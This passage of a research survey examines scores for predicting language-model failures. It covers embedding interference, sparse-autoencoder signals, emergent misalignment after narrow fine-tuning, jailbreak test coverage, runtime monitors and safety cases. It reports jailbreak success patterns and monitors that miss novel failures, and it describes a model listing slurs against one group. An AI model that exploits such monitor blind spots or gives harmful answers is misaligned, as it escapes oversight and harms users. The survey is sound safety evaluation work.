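Developers would like to find questions that are hard for a model before anyone has written them. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to do this by measuring how much the parts of a question overlap in the representation space. A model has many more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts share directions. Lu and colleagues propose that when two such concepts occur together, the model may fail to recover one of them.

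To predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, they give it two simpler prompts, one asking for the author of *1984* and one asking for George Orwell's birth year. They take the embedding of each prompt's last token and subtract the average for prompts of the same type. Without this subtraction, the angles between embeddings mostly reflect the type of prompt. For a set of n embeddings, compositional interference is

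the largest value, over all i, of (1 / n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over every j other than i.

For two embeddings, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.43 at 30 degrees. Lu and colleagues tested only combinations whose parts the model could answer separately, so that a wrong answer would suggest that it had failed to combine them.

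For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855, measured across groups of questions with similar interference rather than across single questions. A correlation across groups can be strong even when interference is a weak predictor of whether a single answer is wrong. For example, if accuracy fell in even steps from 68% to 50% across ten equal groups as interference rose in even steps, the correlation across groups would be −1, but interference would separate wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.57. Lu and colleagues also ranked single questions by interference, which identified failures better than chance.

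The method worked in other languages too. Lu and colleagues compared the embedding of a fact in English with the main directions of variation among texts in another language, and used the overlap to predict whether the model could recall the fact in that language. The predictions beat chance for every language they tested in three models, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that Qwen may store facts directly in Chinese because it was trained heavily on both Chinese and English.

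Of this section's measures, interference comes closest to an advance warning, because it can be measured without the combined question or the model's answer to it. It still requires some known failures, because Lu and colleagues used 10% of the labelled data to choose the layer. It also has little to do with distance from the training data. "Author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" are both ordinary, and the sign of trouble is that their embeddings are too close together. Low dispersion and compressed classes are also signs of crowding, so a detector that flags only inputs far from the training data could miss all three.

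### Extra features in unfamiliar text

LOCA used a sparse autoencoder to explain individual jailbreaks. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use one to detect unfamiliar input, based partly on how well it can rebuild an embedding from its directions, which they call features. Their energy score for an embedding x is

‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ),

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x and s is the median reconstruction error on its training data. The strength of feature i is zᵢ, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which that feature is active. A feature that is active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of strength, and one that is active 20% of the time adds 1.4. The score is therefore high when the autoencoder reconstructs the embedding badly or needs rare features to do so.

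It is hard to be sure that a text is new to a model trained on much of the internet, so Suresh and colleagues first trained a small model on children's stories without typos. Putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in one of its middle layers. They then added typos to MMLU questions. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67% to 51%, and the number of active features rose.

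Typos caused both the extra features and the errors, so this comparison doesn't show that the features predict errors. To show that, Suresh and colleagues would have to compare questions with the same number of typos and check whether those with more extra features were answered wrongly more often. The drop in score may not closely follow the number of typos either. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when typos affected 5% of words, and only 6 more when they affected 75%.

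More relevant evidence comes from a comparison of nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which found that successful jailbreaks activated more features in Llama at the last token of the prompt than failed ones did. The largest reported difference, 10.2 features against 5.3, comes from the 100 features most correlated with success, so choosing those features helped create the difference. The successful and failed prompts also made different requests, so topic could explain some of the difference.

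Suresh and colleagues also tried to correct the extra features by fine-tuning Llama so that its features for error-filled speech transcripts moved closer to its features for the clean text. Llama then answered 58.3% of questions about the transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5%. But its score on clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the gain must have come from something other than making unfamiliar text look familiar.

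The energy score was almost unrelated to Mahalanobis distance, with an absolute correlation below 0.09 on stories with typos in 20% of the words. Two reasonable measures of how unfamiliar a text is to the same model can therefore rank the same texts in almost unrelated orders, so an engineer who wants to use "distance from the training data" has to specify which measure they mean.

### Fine-tuning that changes unrelated answers

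Sometimes the model changes while the inputs stay the same. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a chatbot on insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated prompts, such as "I am bored", an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect with several narrow datasets, including risky financial advice and answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on even the forum's most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though training on the most downvoted ones caused more.

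This failure is hard to detect by measuring distance from ordinary inputs, because "I am bored" is a very ordinary prompt. If an engineer used the insecure code as the reference set instead, the prompt would be far away, but so would every harmless request unrelated to code. If a separate encoder computes the embeddings, fine-tuning the model doesn't change the prompt's distance from a fixed reference set, even though it raises the chance of a harmful answer.

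The chatbot's own embeddings carry more information. Fine-tuning harms some answers much more than others, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether the prompts' embeddings from before fine-tuning could predict which answers would be harmed most. They measured how far each embedding extended along 150 randomly chosen directions, then fitted a regression to the scores that the answers received after fine-tuning. The regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting.

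This is evidence about individual prompts, but the regression needs a sample of answers from the fine-tuned model. It would help an engineer find more cases of a known problem, but it wouldn't reveal the problem in the first place. Zhang and colleagues add that the prompts alone don't determine which answers go bad, because narrow datasets don't all damage the same ones.

They also measured how much a prompt has in common with the fine-tuning prompts. They found the main directions along which the fine-tuning prompts' embeddings vary, then calculated what fraction of the length of a new prompt's embedding lies along those directions. If the only such direction is the first axis, a prompt whose embedding is at (3, 4) from the centre has a fraction of 3 / 5 = 0.6. When they used the last token's embedding, prompts with a larger fraction tended to shift during fine-tuning in much the same way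 as the fine-tuning prompts did.

An embedding can shift without the model giving a harmful answer. But if shifts and harmful answers do occur together, the prompts at risk are those *closest* to the fine-tuning data in the relevant directions, which reverses the usual rule that risk grows with distance from the training data. The prompt "I am bored" may share some of those directions with computer code, even though the subjects are very different.

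### Close variants of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a model is safe near questions it has already answered correctly. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout.

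The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of prompts counted only if the model was right consistently, across the family's variants and on repeated tries. They solved every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but were unreliable.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. The figures also combine inconsistency across repeated tries at the same prompt with inconsistency across variants of a question. As with repeated runs of a jailbreak, no distance computed from a prompt's embedding can separate right from wrong tries at the same prompt, so only inconsistency across variants could show up as a difference in distance.

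Where such failures occur, an input's closeness to a success is weak evidence that it will succeed too. Hamlet's failure continuity helps little here, because a cluster of failures that contains one version of a question but not the other three is small. A general reference set would be no better, since all four versions are ordinary questions.

Kelly and colleagues didn't measure embeddings, so the versions the models got wrong could still turn out to be farther from ordinary inputs, or closer to some boundary, than the ones they got right. For pictures, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, there may be no difference in distance to measure. If a model's embeddings don't encode steam, pictures of a steaming mug and a cold one will have the same embedding, as the dogs and cats did for the classifier that had never learned to tell them apart. The families would be a demanding test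 of any nearness-to-failure score, because it would have to pick out the version a model is about to get wrong from three others that differ from it only slightly.

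## What a safety case could claim from such a score

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its central claim is often a rate, such as fewer than one failure per million requests. Most results so far concern ranking, which doesn't provide a rate. How much that matters depends on how the developer uses the score. The requirements on the score are low for choosing which prompts to test, higher for blocking doubtful prompts once the system is in use, and highest for inferring that untested prompts are safe because they lie close to tested ones.

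### From a ranking to a failure rate

Suppose a model fails on 100 prompts in every million, and a monitor withholds the answer to any prompt that scores above a threshold. In tests, the monitor caught 95% of failures and flagged 20% of ordinary prompts. If these rates hold in use, a million prompts divide as follows.

| | Model fails | Model answers well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 199,980 | 200,075 |
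| Passed | 5 | 799,920 | 799,925 |

Among the prompts that pass, the failure rate is 5 in 799,925, or about 6 per million, a sixteenth of the original rate. In general, the rate falls by a factor of

share of all prompts passed / share of failures missed,

which is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 here. The price is about 200,000 false alarms. Only one flag in 2,100 is a real failure, and staff who spent a minute on each would need more than 3,300 hours.

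The sixteenfold cut requires the monitor to catch 95% of failures that nobody has seen yet, too. Suppose 50 of the 100 failures are of a new kind, which the monitor flags no more often than ordinary prompts. It then misses an average of 2.5 familiar failures and 40 new ones, so the failure rate among unflagged prompts falls only from 100 to 53 per million. With Google's selected probe for cyberattack requests, the rate would fall about 41-fold if failures in use resembled the known jailbreaks, but only 2.4-fold if they resembled the red-teaming prompts.

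The 95% catch rate is also an estimate. If the monitor caught 95 of 100 failures in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would halve the benefit.

A developer can instead run the whole system, monitor included, and count failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a rate of p with 95% confidence requires that chance to be 5% or less, so n must be at least about 3 / p. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. The prompts have to follow the operational profile, and a person or program has to grade every answer correctly. The monitor in the example would not pass, because three million prompts that it let through would contain about 19 failures.

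Structural engineers can calculate a bridge's failure probability from its distance to the limit state, without data from three million bridges. A distance with the same properties would be just as valuable for language models.

### Choosing what to test

To be useful for choosing tests, a score only has to help testers find more distinct failures than they would with random selection or a simple rule in the same number of trials. A poor score wastes testers' effort but doesn't invalidate the failures they find.

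*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for whole sets of jailbreak tests. It estimates how much of the relevant part of a model's representation space the tests cover, much as programmers measure how much of their code a set of tests runs. The measure follows three design principles. Rewording a prompt already in the set should not raise coverage, and neither should adding harmless prompts. Successful jailbreaks should raise it more than other harmful prompts do.

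They start with 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm, and record the model's embeddings in four middle layers. In each layer they find the 64 directions along which these prompts vary most. A new prompt's activation along direction j is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the prompt's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the 100 prompts and vⱼ is the direction. Three of the six coverage criteria treat directions separately, for example by counting how many of them at least one test activates strongly. The other three look at combinations, such as pairs of directions that a single test activates together. With four directions, a test that activates directions 1 and 2 and another that activates 2 and 3 would cover three of the four directions but only two of the six possible pairs.

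The table shows the average increase in coverage, across the six criteria and three 7-billion-parameter models, when Wei and colleagues added different prompts to a test set. The older measures count activity in individual neurons.

| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Older measures, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Older measures, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
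| Rewordings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

RACC is clearly better than the older measures at ignoring harmless prompts, which inflate those measures more than anything else does. The evidence that it rewards successful jailbreaks is weaker. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, jailbreaks raised coverage for Vicuna-7B by 7.63% and other harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. Wei and colleagues also varied the settings of each criterion on Vicuna and write that the jailbreaks' advantage persisted. But in their detailed results, jailbreaks raised coverage less than other harmful prompts in 29 of 36 settings, and more in only four.

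In a more practical test, Wei and colleagues used RACC to pick prompts from a pool in which half were rewordings or harmless prompts. Halfway through the SORRY-Bench pool, 70% of the prompts picked with RACC were useful, compared with 25% for the older measures. RACC therefore did better than random selection, which would give about 50%. Its lead over the older measures proves little, because they did worse than random selection.

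RACC's coverage score depends on which harms appear in the prompts it starts from. When Wei and colleagues built the directions from two categories of harm, tests from other categories scored 25% lower on coverage than tests from the same two. They present this as evidence that RACC responds to specific safety concepts. It also means that RACC scores tests too low when they target a harm that nobody thought to include in the starting prompts.

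The directions may reflect phrasing too, because they describe how harmful prompts differ from one another rather than from harmless ones. The direction that Wei and colleagues associate with violence and weapons was especially active for "How to make a crossbow at home?" and "How to make a spear at home?", which share a sentence pattern as well as a topic. The prompt that added the most new pairs of directions only asked how the model protects user data from hackers.

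RACC requires access to the model's internals, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with test sets built for the purpose. Within those limits, a safety case could cite high coverage as evidence that the tests were varied, but not that the model is safe, because coverage doesn't depend on whether the model refused.

### Stopping doubtful inputs

A monitor that blocks inputs during operation needs a threshold set beforehand, with a known catch rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold. Both rates must be measured against the model's own errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that monitors should look for inputs the model gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope, whether or not those inputs are out of distribution.

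Guérin and colleagues asked how safe a classifier would be with a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which they could simulate because they knew the source of every image. They tested 54 scenarios, each combining ordinary images with images of new classes, blurred or otherwise altered images, or adversarial attacks. Even in most of the new-class scenarios, where every foreign image is an error, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors because the classifiers also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly. When they compared six real monitors, those that best detected foreign images were not always those that best detected errors.

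The 7% depends on how many foreign images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of ordinary images and on all foreign images, which belong to a new class. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector misses 700 of 10,700 errors, or 6.5%. With 10,000 ordinary images and only 100 foreign ones, it misses 700 of 800, or 88%. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare, most failures may occur on ordinary inputs, which an OOD detector is designed to let through.

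Such a monitor can still support a claim in a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a person. The OOD monitor is an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so if the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake. This is meant to keep the car from braking for objects that aren't people.

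Borg and colleagues set numerical requirements, and engineers who had not developed the network tested it on simulated people and objects that the developers had not used.

| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The network alone makes too many false detections, but with the monitor it meets both requirements. Within 80 metres, however, the monitor rejected nine correct detections for every false one. In an earlier test with different simulated people, the same threshold raised the share of missed pedestrians only from 0.28% to 0.31%.

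About 92% of the additional misses involved a single figure, a male construction worker. The network had failed to detect him in fewer than 0.1% of images, so the monitor was mostly rejecting correct detections because he looked unfamiliar. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly, so a single mistake can last. Borg and colleagues switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it couldn't reliably tell people from cylinders at that range.

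SMIRK's safety case is still a useful model because it claims only that the network and monitor together met stated limits under stated conditions: a simulated country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no deliberate attacks. It doesn't claim that reconstruction error measures nearness to failure. The developer of a public chatbot can't restrict the conditions so tightly, since users choose the prompts and some will look for prompts that get ordinary scores.

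Aviation researchers have adopted the distinction between foreign inputs and errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. Guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency covers monitoring of a model's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that only the last of these still lacks an established kind of monitor. It proposes discarding a prediction when the embedding lacks the features the model is known to rely on. This should catch some confident errors on images that look normal, though a model could still combine the right features wrongly.

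Even a score that targets errors needs a threshold, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to set one. The study applied four monitoring methods to six image classifiers and tested the 24 resulting monitors against nine threats, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. Setting the threshold with examples of the threat the monitor would face worked best. Using examples of the other eight threats gave worse results than using ordinary images alone by one measure of performance, and made no significant difference by another. An operator who measures a 95% catch rate on known failures should therefore expect a lower rate on a new kind of failure.

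### Inferring safety between tested points

A developer needs an upper limit on how fast the probability of failure can rise with embedding distance in order to reason from tested prompts to untested ones, as engineers do with loads on a lever. Testing can show that a proposed limit is too low, but showing that it is high enough requires an argument from the model's structure. Existing methods for calculating a safe radius around a text don't scale to large models.

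Developers already make claims about how their models behave on untested prompts. These claims appear in system cards, which report a model's safety tests and expected behaviour. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples to such claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They identified 56 safety claims, of which 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Only 17 of these had a relevant prompt among the 97 they selected from SORRY-Bench. For nine of the 17, a harmful answer to a prompt the model should have refused would count as evidence against the claim.

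Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 prompts. Moshood and colleagues then generated 1,836 variants by replacing words, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, paraphrasing, switching between first and third person, or naming a different social group. Three automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but complied with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these as cases where the request was still harmful and the model had complied. That is about one in 180 responses to variants of refused prompts. Still, the 19 cases contradicted six of the nine claims. In one, Claude refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another, and it did the same in four further runs.

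Some of the contradictions are debatable. The slurs contradicted a claim from a passage about a benchmark for bias in question answering, and the reviewers agreed only moderately on which claims a refusal could test. Moshood and colleagues report that they observed no counterexample to the other three claims, but they do not describe those claims as verified.

The results also show why closeness in an embedding space is a weak basis for inference. Except where the last change was to the social group, every variant had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to its original. In 159 of the 312 flagged cases, the variant no longer had the original's harmful intent. A change of social group was the last step in only 100 of the 312, so at least 59 of those 159 variants met the 0.85 threshold. A model that refused such an original and answered its variant may have been right both times. The similarities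 came from a small general-purpose encoder, so another representation might separate these requests better.

A single nearby failure also makes any valid cap very loose. Suppose a model virtually never fails on one prompt but fails 80% of the time on a variant at a cosine distance of 0.15. The cap must then allow the failure probability to rise by at least 0.8 / 0.15, or about 5.3 per unit of distance. Even around a perfectly safe prompt, that cap guarantees a failure rate below one in a million only within a distance of about 0.0000002, which is too small to be useful.

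Instead of relying on a cap, developers could divide prompts into regions and sample from each. Showing that a region's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, so 1,000 regions would take 30 million. The assurance would then come from the sampling, and the distance would only define the regions.

### How to validate a score

Before seeing any test results, researchers should choose the encoder, layer, reference set and threshold, define failure, and decide how they will grade answers. Otherwise they can end up choosing a score that did well only by chance. If they tried 100 independent and worthless scores on 50 failures and 50 correct answers, the best would typically have an AUROC of about 0.65. They should also test the chosen score on every task they intend to use it for, because the best score for one kind of question is often a poor one for another.

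The test should include kinds of failure that researchers did not use to design the monitor. Dang and colleagues provide a template, leaving out each threat in turn. For a chatbot, the kinds might be invented citations, wrong doses, faulty code, help with fraud and help with hacking. Researchers would design the monitor and set its threshold using four of these, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each had been left out. They should report all five catch rates, because the average can be high even if the monitor misses one kind completely. If the rates were 98%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 40%, the average would be 85%, but the monitor could easily catch only about 40% of a new kind of failure.

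Even five good results are weak evidence that the monitor will work on a sixth kind of failure. If the five kinds are a random sample of all kinds of failure and the monitor works on every one, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it works on more than 55% of kinds (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). In practice the sample isn't random, because it contains the kinds that people have already noticed.

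The score also has to beat simple baselines, such as the length or topic of the prompt or answer, and the answer's probability. For one model's answers from documents, counting tokens worked better than all 46 scores that researchers had tested. The fairest comparison lets each method flag the same share of prompts. If flagging the longest 20% of prompts already caught 80% of failures, the failure rate among passed prompts would fall fourfold without any embeddings. The monitor in the earlier example would then add only the improvement from fourfold to sixteenfold. Researchers should also check that the score still predicts failure among prompts of similar length and topic.

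Researchers also need to check the grading. In the study of system cards, automated judges reported 16 times as many failures as human reviewers confirmed, and nobody reviewed the answers the judges had passed. People should grade a random sample of both flagged and passed answers, preferably from real traffic. At the rate in the first example, a sample of 10,000 passed prompts would probably contain no failures, so it could reveal a badly broken monitor but couldn't confirm a rate of 6 per million.

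A developer who completed these steps could claim, for example, "On traffic like last month's, this version of the monitor catches at least 90% of these five kinds of failure and flags no more than 20% of ordinary prompts." The claim would need new evidence after any update to the model or change in its users.
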